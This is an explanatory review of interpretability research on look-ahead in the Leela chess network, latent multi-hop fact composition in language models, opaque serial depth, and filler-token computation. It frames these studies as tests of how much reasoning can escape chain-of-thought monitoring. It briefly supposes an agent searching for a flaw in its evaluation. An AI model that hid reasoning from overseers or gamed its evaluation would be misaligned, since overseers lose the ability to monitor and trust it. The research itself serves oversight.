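Selection also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the chosen puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, most of the effects are much weaker, and the result for L12H12 reverses, so that the other 4,095 entries together matter more than the single one. The tests therefore support look-ahead most strongly in sacrifices, and the mechanism through L12H12 may not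 extend much beyond them.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate. The network did not depend strongly on any single head in 122 and 123 puzzles. Another head, L12H17, was more important in longer lines without checkmate.

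Cruz then extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the third and fourth moves also share a square, but hardly any in 11233 puzzles, where the fourth and fifth moves do. The third move shows the same contrast between 112 and 122 puzzles. This suggests that the network reuses some of its mechanisms for moves at different distances ahead, which would be harder to explain with a separate memorised rule for each tactic. The pattern has exceptions, though, and holds only partly for the seventh move.

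The evidence that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead is weaker than the evidence for the third move. Cruz used 2,200 seven-move puzzles, which he filtered less strictly because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. In the type for which he gives detailed probe results, the probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low and only slightly better than on a network with random weights. He puts the seventh move near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

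A network could look further along one line without comparing it with others. To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. Only 609 puzzles met all his conditions, and the groups for which he shows results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

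If the two lines are A and B, patching the target of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A. Patching the target of B's third move often had the same effect, and the same held with the lines reversed. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. The result does suggest that it looks ahead along both lines in the same pass, since information about B's later move affects the choice.

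It does not show that the network compares the outcomes, because the probabilities of all moves have to add up to 100%. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching halves the weight behind B and changes nothing else, the share of A becomes

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.225 + 0.10) = 0.58

The probability of A rises from 45% to 58%, and its log-odds rise by 0.53, even though the network has not changed its assessment of A. Two independent calculations, one for each line, would therefore produce the effect that Cruz found. His ablations suggest that the calculations are independent, because in the two-line puzzles L12H12 passed information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines.

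A network can still choose well this way if each line's score reflects how good its outcome is. This is search in the strict sense only if the network also predicts and evaluates those outcomes, which Cruz doesn't show. He accepts that his tests can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A stronger test would change only how line B ends, for example by making its final position worse, and check whether the network's preference changes accordingly.

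### Solutions that the network finds and loses

Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) examines similar puzzles that Leela fails to solve. It uses a method called the logit lens to read out a move after each layer. The method sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes what remains through the policy head, which shows the move the network would play if its computation stopped there.

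The moves chosen at intermediate layers are meaningful but much weaker than the final ones. When Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play against each other, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

In 8,648 puzzles, called forgotten puzzles, the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly the same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved in its final output. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela also gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the line reaches it, so the network can finish the line if the first move is made for it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, instead of the correct one.

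A correct move can rank first in an early layer for poor reasons, such as a general preference for captures, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Of the 5,597 puzzles they could patch, 85.9% met their criterion for look-ahead, which compares the effect of patching the third move's target square with that of patching random squares.

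Finding look-ahead in the network doesn't establish that it produced the correct move in the earlier layers. A further test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single entry in L12H12 caused the correct move to lose first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 entries were cut instead. Cutting a similar entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

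These rates are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes through the network. Still, for many puzzles the experiment doesn't show whether look-ahead or something simpler had ranked the correct move first. The evidence establishes that Leela sometimes finds a solution through look-ahead and then plays something else, but not that this happens in all 8,648 puzzles.

### Steering against safe play

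Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, meaning moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they took formulas for king safety and threats from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these quantities on average. The late layers gave more weight to safety and less to attack than the earlier ones.

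They then used 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. To steer the network away from this preference, they shifted the second-to-last layer's activations in the opposite direction on every square, by half the activations' average size. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength.

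On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share the network solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering, but failed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions improved the results far less, so the gain does not come only from disturbing the network.

With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at any layer. In these puzzles, the late layers had no earlier solution to override. Steering makes the network play more aggressively, which helps it solve puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. For some of the 71.7%, steering may therefore have just favoured an attacking move rather than restored a line the network had already found.

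Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection. They found that the Stockfish concepts that more closely track captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves also tend to steer better. But steering with the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts. They also steered the network at an early layer and tracked the log-odds of the correct move through the later ones. About three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakened a late override. A preference for safe play is therefore a likely cause of many of the failures, although nobody has traced how the weights produce it.

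### From mechanism to behaviour

The forgotten puzzles show that Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead mechanism favours. Look-ahead is one influence on the final scores, and a competing preference can outweigh it. To predict the move, a researcher would also have to measure the strength of the other influences in that position. For the same reason, a wrong move doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead.

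When the network chooses safe moves in the forgotten puzzles, it departs from the search it was trained to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. They suggest that safe play is sensible in most training positions and that the network carries it over to rare ones where it is wrong.

The full engine behaves differently again, because the external search can correct the policy network. The table shows how often the engine played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could search. In the last column, the search took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

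| Search limit (positions) | Normal network | Moves from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

When limited to searching one position, the engine plays the policy network's top move. A test at that setting would badly underestimate how well the engine can do on these puzzles with a longer search. Removing the final layer is not a general remedy, because without search the shortened network would solve about 3,800 forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the 23,601 that the full network solves.

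## Testing whether a language model combines facts without writing the steps

In tests on language models, researchers look for the bridge entity, the unstated answer that links two facts, much as the chess researchers looked for a later move. If a model uses the bridge entity to reach its final answer, researchers should be able to read that entity in the model's activations, and changing it there should change the answer.

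The result matters for correcting a model's knowledge and for overseeing the model. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues explain in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) that if a model stores a combined fact separately from its parts, editing one part leaves the combined answer out of date. Balesni, Korbak and Evans argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that if models struggle to combine even two facts without writing the steps, the more complex reasoning behind serious harm may also have to appear in the chain of thought, where people can monitor it.

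### The two-hop test

One of Yang and colleagues' examples is the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop leads from the song to its singer, Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge entity. The second hop leads from him to his mother, Lula. A full test has five steps:

1. Give the model each hop separately: "The singer of 'Superstition' is" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Keep the question only if the model completes both correctly. Otherwise, a wrong two-hop answer may just reflect a missing fact.
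2. Give the model the two-hop question and accept only an immediate answer, with no written steps.
3. Remove the questions that the model can answer by a shortcut.
4. Look for the bridge entity in the activations while the model processes the question.
5. Change the bridge entity inside the network, for example to Michael Jackson, and check whether the model now names his mother.

The fifth step matters because a model may not use everything that its activations contain. Most studies carry out only some of these steps.

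### Counting correct answers without the shortcuts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) look for shortcuts in *Hopping Too Late* by asking each question again with a piece missing. Removing the first subject from the example leaves "The mother of the singer is". A model that still answers "Lula" can't have worked it out from the song, so it is probably guessing a common answer. Removing the first relation instead leaves "The mother of 'Superstition' is", and a correct answer suggests that the model associates the song directly with Lula.

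Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows both facts for 600 two-hop questions and answers 150 of the questions correctly, a success rate of 25%. When the experimenters remove the first subject, the model still answers 90 of those 150 correctly. Excluding these 90 questions leaves 60 correct answers out of 510, or 11.8%. Dividing 60 by the original 600 would wrongly count the 90 questions as failures, when they don't show whether the model combined the facts.

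If the model also answers 15 of the remaining 60 correctly without the first relation, 45 of 495 are left, or 9.1%.

The corrected rate may still be too low, because a model could combine the facts for a question whose answer it could also have guessed. It may also be too high, because a model gives some memorised answers only in response to the complete question. Removing one piece of the question would then make the model fail, and the experimenters would wrongly count its original answer as reasoning.

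Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their controls removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, but could change a success rate by a much larger percentage. In the invented example, the first control removes 15% of the questions but 60% of the correct answers.

### Early evidence from LLaMA-2

Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on 45,595 two-hop questions covering 52 types of fact combination, such as "mother of song's singer". They measured how often the activations changed in the way that two-step reasoning predicts, rather than how many answers were correct.

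To test the first hop, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. They applied it to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to get the probability that the next word would be "Stevie", the first part of the bridge entity's name. They then compared this with the probability after replacing the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model identifies the singer, the original wording should give "Stevie" the higher probability.

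For the second hop, they changed the hidden state slightly to strengthen the bridge entity:

x′ = x + α∇R(x)

Here x is the hidden state, R(x) is the logarithm of the probability just described, ∇R(x) is the direction in which R rises fastest, and α sets the size of the change. They then checked whether the model's response moved closer to its response to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the similarity as

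C = −½H(p₂, p₁) − ½H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the next-word probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop sentences. H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when one set of probabilities predicts the other well. A question counted as a success if C began to rise as α increased from zero.

The table shows the success rate at the best layer of each model.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
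|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second, and even the first-hop result needs some caution. In the smallest model, the comparison with another song gave its highest rate at the last layer, where the measure is the probability that the next word is "Stevie". A song title often comes right before the performer's name in ordinary text, so the model could favour "Stevie" without using that name to find his mother. The comparison with another relation is more informative because the song title stays the same.

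The second-hop test measures only the direction of change, so a tiny shift towards the one-hop response counts as much as a large one. A shift of either size counts even if the answer stays the same.

Both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of questions in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But if the hops succeeded independently at their separate rates of 71% and 64%, they would succeed together in 45% of questions. So the model doesn't seem much more likely to use the bridge entity when it recalls it than when it doesn't. This comparison is rough because the two rates peak at different layers.

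Results also vary widely by type of question, which an average doesn't show. For up to 23% of the types, both hops succeeded in more than 64% of questions. One such type asks for the national anthem of the country led by a named president.

Yang and colleagues did not remove shortcuts or require their intervention to produce a different answer. Later researchers have added both checks and have taught models invented facts, which the models can't have memorised beforehand. Balesni and colleagues, citing later work, report that memorised answers explain most but not all of models' success on two-hop questions about real facts without written steps. They add that searching a whole training set for such answers is very hard.

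### Early layers for the first hop, later layers for the second

Biran and colleagues proposed that the model first identifies Stevie Wonder in its early layers, at the position of the word "Superstition". In their account, attention then carries this information to the last word of the question in the middle layers, and later layers retrieve his mother.

This order could explain why a model fails on a question even when it has stored both facts, since a forward pass goes through each layer only once. If the information about Stevie Wonder's mother is stored in layer 12, but the model doesn't identify him until layer 20, the pass has already gone beyond the layer with that information. The Sokoban agent avoids this problem by repeating its layers, and a language model can avoid it by writing "Stevie Wonder" in a chain of thought.

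Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to locate the steps. The method uses a second prompt that contains short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder with a hidden state from the two-hop question and had the model continue the text. If any of three continuations named the bridge entity, they counted the entity as present in that hidden state.

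The researchers studied six models. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable and the share of failures that a further experiment could correct.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failures | Final answer, correct answers | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
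| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

For correct answers, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer, on average, in every model. The averages are less informative about failures, because the bridge entity appeared later than it did for correct answers in four models but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The averages also leave out many questions, since Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the subject in only 41% to 78% of cases.

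In the further experiment, back-patching, Biran and colleagues took the hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue. This let the model use its earlier layers again. They did this separately at the first subject and at the last word, and the ranges in the table cover both positions. In 32% to 66% of the failures, the model then answered correctly for at least one pair of layers.

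These rates show what is possible with the best choice of layers, which nobody would know in advance. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of an earlier and a later layer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because neighbouring pairs have similar effects and the successes clustered at particular layers. At the last word, for example, inserting upper-layer hidden states into lower layers worked best. The pattern fits late resolution, but the rates don't measure how many failures late resolution causes.

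### Three and four hops

Biran and colleagues expected longer questions to work similarly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, using questions of up to four hops. The table includes a question only if the model correctly answered each of its single-hop questions.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
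|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 233 of 531 (44%) | 133 of 499 (27%) | 42 of 220 (19%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 609 of 1,029 (59%) | 330 of 807 (41%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

These percentages count every correct answer, however the model reached it, so they don't measure how often the model used unwritten reasoning. Llama 3's equal results on three-hop and four-hop questions are suspicious, because each extra step should add another chance of failure. The four-hop questions may be easier in some other way, or their answers may be easier to guess.

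Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes on the correctly answered questions. On two-hop questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order, with the bridge entity first becoming readable at the subject around layer 4.6 and the answer at the last word around layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at the last word around layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity became readable at the subject around layer 5.6. They call this layer-order inversion.

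A model that resolves each hop in turn must identify the first bridge entity before it can produce the final answer. GPT-J's averages don't clearly show the reverse order (inversion). Its four-hop answers appeared around layer 9.5, after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4, though only 42 questions contributed to that result. Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions and found that inversion became more common as the number of hops increased.

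They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. To test whether this early recall affects the answer, they ran the model with noise added to the first subject. They then copied one activation at a time from the noisy run into the normal run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They conclude that recall in early layers at the end of the question helps select the answer, especially in the weaker model and on longer questions.

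An early answer could also come from a shortcut. A question about a country's capital may make well-known capitals more likely answers before the model has worked out which country is meant, and one of them will sometimes be right. Repeating the measurement with the first subject removed from the question would help to distinguish this shortcut from combining facts. If the answer still appears just as early, it doesn't depend on the chain of facts.

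Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, so this challenge doesn't affect the two-hop results of Biran and colleagues. But longer questions may not follow the same order, and a model may not compute entities in the order in which a decoder can first read them.

### Changing the bridge entity

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes replacing the bridge entity with a different one in the language model Gemma-2-27B, whereas *Hopping Too Late* moves a model's own information to another layer. The prompts are puzzles such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," whose answer is Beijing. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, and the country that links each city to its capital never appears in the prompt.

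In one demonstration, the normal puzzle is about capitals and ends with "Florence", so the answer is Rome. A second puzzle is about telephone codes and ends with "Oshawa", a city in Canada. When the experimenters copied the output of a few attention heads from the telephone puzzle into the capital puzzle, Gemma assigned substantial probability to Ottawa.

The answer to the second puzzle is a telephone code, so the experimenters can't have copied "Ottawa" as a finished answer. The copied activations must have supplied something specific to Canada, which the rest of the network combined with the request for a capital. A stored association between Florence and Rome can't explain this result.

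In one set of puzzles, the experimenters changed just one pair of heads in this way. Before the change, the new country's capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Afterward, it was the model's first choice more than 40% of the time and ranked in its top ten at least 73% of the time. A smaller Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism.

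This is the most direct evidence that a model uses a bridge entity, but the task favours this result. The puzzles come with up to 20 worked examples, which improve accuracy and strengthen the mechanism. Countries' capitals are also among the most common facts in training text. The experiment shows that Gemma can combine facts in this way, but it doesn't show that Gemma normally does so when answering a plain question about a singer's mother.

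### Teaching a model invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented facts to control what a model could have memorised. In their fictional world, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned models on these facts, meaning they trained finished models further, and then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

They created 693 such groups of names. For 450 groups, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models could practise combining facts. For the other 243 groups, it included only the single facts. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings to help the models learn the fact instead of one sentence.

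Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could combine them well when they wrote the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the 243 new groups stayed at chance. Balesni and colleagues also checked whether Llama and Qwen gave the right answers higher probability than answers shuffled between questions. The probabilities were almost the same, so the two models are unlikely to have an ability too small to show up in their accuracy.

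Late resolution alone can't explain such a complete failure. If the models stored facts evenly across their layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues still tried to force the right order in Llama. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, then trained all layers on two-hop questions. Accuracy without written steps did not improve.

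The researchers also trained layer 10 of Llama to represent the bridge entity whenever the question referred to it. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The models did better when the related facts appeared together. If Llama saw both facts in the same training document, it answered some of the new two-hop questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues point out that this may be because "Russ" then becomes a direct predictor of "Showing", which would be a shortcut rather than reasoning. Llama also sometimes succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts among ten unrelated groups of facts. This is better evidence that it can combine facts, because it had no earlier association to rely on.

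In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues combined invented facts with real ones. For example, they trained Llama on the statement that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite programming language. This training did not include the answer, Martin Odersky, so Llama had to retrieve it from what it had learned about Scala earlier.

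Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing the steps. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined them correctly, roughly three times its actual score.

Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence of unwritten two-hop reasoning, because shortcuts could not produce it. Their argument is convincing for favourite programming languages, but some invented facts may be easier to guess. One of their examples gives Finland as Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so Llama might guess the country from the name. This weakness affects only certain questions and can't easily explain the whole result.

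They did not establish why one real fact makes such a difference. They tentatively suggest that a model may represent an entity differently when it produces the name as an answer than when it uses the name to look something up. "Hay" appeared in training as Russ's spouse and separately as a person born in Showing, and the two representations may not match. A real entity such as Scala has appeared in both roles many times before fine-tuning, which may have made its two representations more similar.

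### What pretraining has to supply

Fine-tuning adds facts to a model that has already done most of its learning in pretraining, the main stage of training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) also controlled pretraining in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university.

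Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups, and nobody had a friend or enemy in the other group. In most experiments, the pretraining text about the first group also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. The pretraining text about the second group contained only single facts. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about three quarters of the first group, and tested them on the rest of the first group and all of the second.

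Without the combined text, a model answered at least 93% of single-fact questions but only 1% to 8% of two-hop questions. The best mixture of combined text raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on questions about people in the first group who were left out of fine-tuning. For the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under every condition.

Accuracy stayed at 2% when the added text gave both the friend's name and birthday. When the text left out the name, accuracy rose to 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with a structured database format. Naming the friend should help a model that learns to reason through the friend's identity, so the models may instead have learned to associate particular people with answers. Karmim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the second group's failure. The 76% is weak evidence of unwritten reasoning because the pretraining text had already combined facts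 about the same people.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model needs exposure to combined facts during pretraining. Balesni and colleagues' results suggest a narrower condition. Llama could sometimes identify the creator of Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, Scala, although it had never seen her in any combination of facts. It had probably seen Scala in many. A model may therefore need to have seen only the bridge entity, not the first subject, in combined facts. The second group in Karmim and colleagues' study could not test this possibility, because the model had seen neither the first person nor the friend in such combinations.

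Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%, even for the people in the combined text. That text covered only two hops, and the models did not extend the pattern to a third. Karmim and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yao and colleagues that models can learn longer combinations, but the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. If each extra hop required ten times as much data, for example, four hops would require a hundred times as much as two.

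Document packing, which places several documents in one training sequence to save computation, can also bring facts together during training. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, packed articles from lists that included the ones needed to answer the same question. On one set of questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 57% after training with one article per sequence, 68% with six and 63% with ten. The gains depended on letting the model attend from one article to another.

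The models in this study wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, and they did worse if they skipped this step, so the study does not test unwritten reasoning. The word "latent" in its title means that the facts came from memory instead of the prompt. The result is still relevant because a model has to recall facts before it can combine them, but an improvement in written recall does not imply an improvement in unwritten reasoning.

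### Larger and newer models

Balesni and colleagues tested several frontier models on Biran and colleagues' real-world questions. The models did better with a chain of thought than without one, although the gap may shrink as models grow. A smaller gap could mean better reasoning or more memorised answers, and shortcut controls remove only some of the memorised answers. Balesni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which traced two-hop reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a shortcut operating alongside it. A model may therefore both reason and use a shortcut on the same question.

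Karmim and colleagues say that the difficulty persists in recent frontier models such as Claude and Gemini, but the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025. Their own models had at most 774 million parameters, and accuracy on unexposed people stayed at 1% across the three sizes they compared. That range is too narrow to predict how models hundreds of times larger would behave. The three- and four-hop results come from GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, which are also far behind the leading models of 2026, so none of these failures shows that current models would fail too.

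Tests that use trivia questions may also be a poor guide to the reasoning that overseers worry about. For example, an agent looking for a flaw in its evaluation may find most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Balesni and colleagues found that models can sometimes combine facts in the prompt without written steps, even when they fail to combine the same kind of facts learned separately during training.

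## Measuring how much reasoning a language model can do unwritten

The number of layers in a language model limits how many dependent reasoning steps it can take without writing any of them down. Researchers can calculate an upper limit from the model's design alone, but they need experiments to find out how much of the depth its layers provide is used after training.

### Dependent steps and parallel steps

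Within a forward pass, a step that depends on another step's result has to happen in a later layer. The model can carry a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a new token. Steps that don't depend on each other can happen in the same layer, because the model processes all its input tokens in parallel.

A small tree shows the difference.

```
A
├── B
└── C
    ├── D
    └── E
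        ├── F
        └── G
            ├── H
            └── I
```

Suppose a model must get from A to I and has to choose between B and C as its first step. It is given only the pairs of letters that are connected. It can work backward from I. The parent of I is G, the parent of G is E, and the parent of E is C, which is directly below A. Each lookup needs the result of the one before.

The other method is to merge pieces of the path. In the first round, the model joins A–C to C–E and, at the same time, E–G to G–I. In the second round, it joins the two halves. A path of n edges takes n − 1 joins if the model adds one edge at a time, but only about log₂ n rounds if it merges neighbouring pieces. For 16 edges, that is 15 joins or 4 rounds. Merging needs more space because the model also has to build pieces of other branches that turn out not to be on the path.

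Some problems probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites widely believed conjectures in complexity theory that imply low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems that a step-by-step program solves efficiently. One example is planning when actions have uncertain outcomes.

They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read, such as the prompt and the next token. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, their upper bound for an input of T tokens is

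11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the maximum input length, this gives a limit of 11,662 elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications. Doubling the input adds only 20 more. Because the limit is measured in elementary operations, it does not translate into a number of reasoning steps. It also doesn't apply to recall, since a model can look up a memorised answer in few steps however long the original calculation was.

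In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that a similar measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, any large improvement in unwritten reasoning since GPT-4 must have come mainly from better use of the available depth.

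The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the drafts between rounds, and roughly 48 times if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if it comes from a model first trained to imitate human-readable material, even if later training makes the model's chain of thought hard to follow. A low score therefore does not guarantee that overseers can understand what the model writes.

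Models may also leave much of their depth unused. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped single layers in language models acting as agents and measured how much the later layers changed. In one coding task, few layers depended strongly on earlier ones in the first turn, but many did by the fourth. They conclude that harder planning uses more layers. However, their measure takes the largest change at any token, and later turns contain more tokens, so some of the increase could come from length alone.

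### A transformer that climbs trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced how a small transformer uses its layers on the tree problem. The transformer has six layers, with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It learned from 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. The prompt lists the edges, the goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root one node at a time. It needs to search up the tree to choose each node, but it has no room to write out that search. It wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

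In the first layer, the model stores each node's parent alongside the node and copies the goal to the last position, where it will produce its answer. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node the model has reached. In the tree above, the second layer would find G, the third E and the fourth C. A model with six layers can therefore do at most five lookups.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should mean the same thing if the account is correct. For example, they could replace the third layer's attention output with its output for a different tree in which E is also two edges above the goal. If that output only identifies E, the model should perform as well as before. They score the result as

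(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L is the model's average error after the replacement, for random guessing and in normal use. A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm. The score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the account still described most of what the first four layers did, but replacing the outputs of the last two made the model confidently wrong.

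For longer paths, the model climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces at otherwise unused positions, such as commas, and later joins them to the piece at the last position. A probe recovered the stored pieces with an F1 score of about 93%. Replacing the activations at these positions after the fourth layer had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a clear effect on longer paths. The model therefore partly makes up for its limited depth by working in parallel.

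The model also uses a simpler rule, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step look-ahead, but it is a heuristic in the sense used here because it does not depend on where the goal is. The rule works well when the path is long because few nodes are left for side branches. In the tree above, it would make the right choice at every step until G, since B, D and F are all dead ends. The 99.7% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of a search from the goal than the interventions are.

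This is one of the most complete accounts of multi-step reasoning inside a transformer, but the model learned only to find paths in trees. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that instead solves such trees by writing out more steps.

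### Computing over meaningless tokens

Large language models can also use filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which carry no information about the question but give the models more hidden states to compute with. These tokens add almost no depth, because they pass through the same layers in parallel and don't carry results from the last layer back to the first. Any benefit should therefore come mainly from extra parallel computation.

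In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly, but they warn against assuming that larger models would fail too. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found gains from filler in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt, who found gains in Claude and Gemini models, including on three-hop factual questions.

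One task is a system of equations such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21", with the question "what is 3da − 79?" The model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, multiply by 3 to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164. The variable names are nonsense and the numbers are random, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. In other tasks, the model has to add two numbers it must recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, or give the last letter of a city's name when the question describes the city without naming it.

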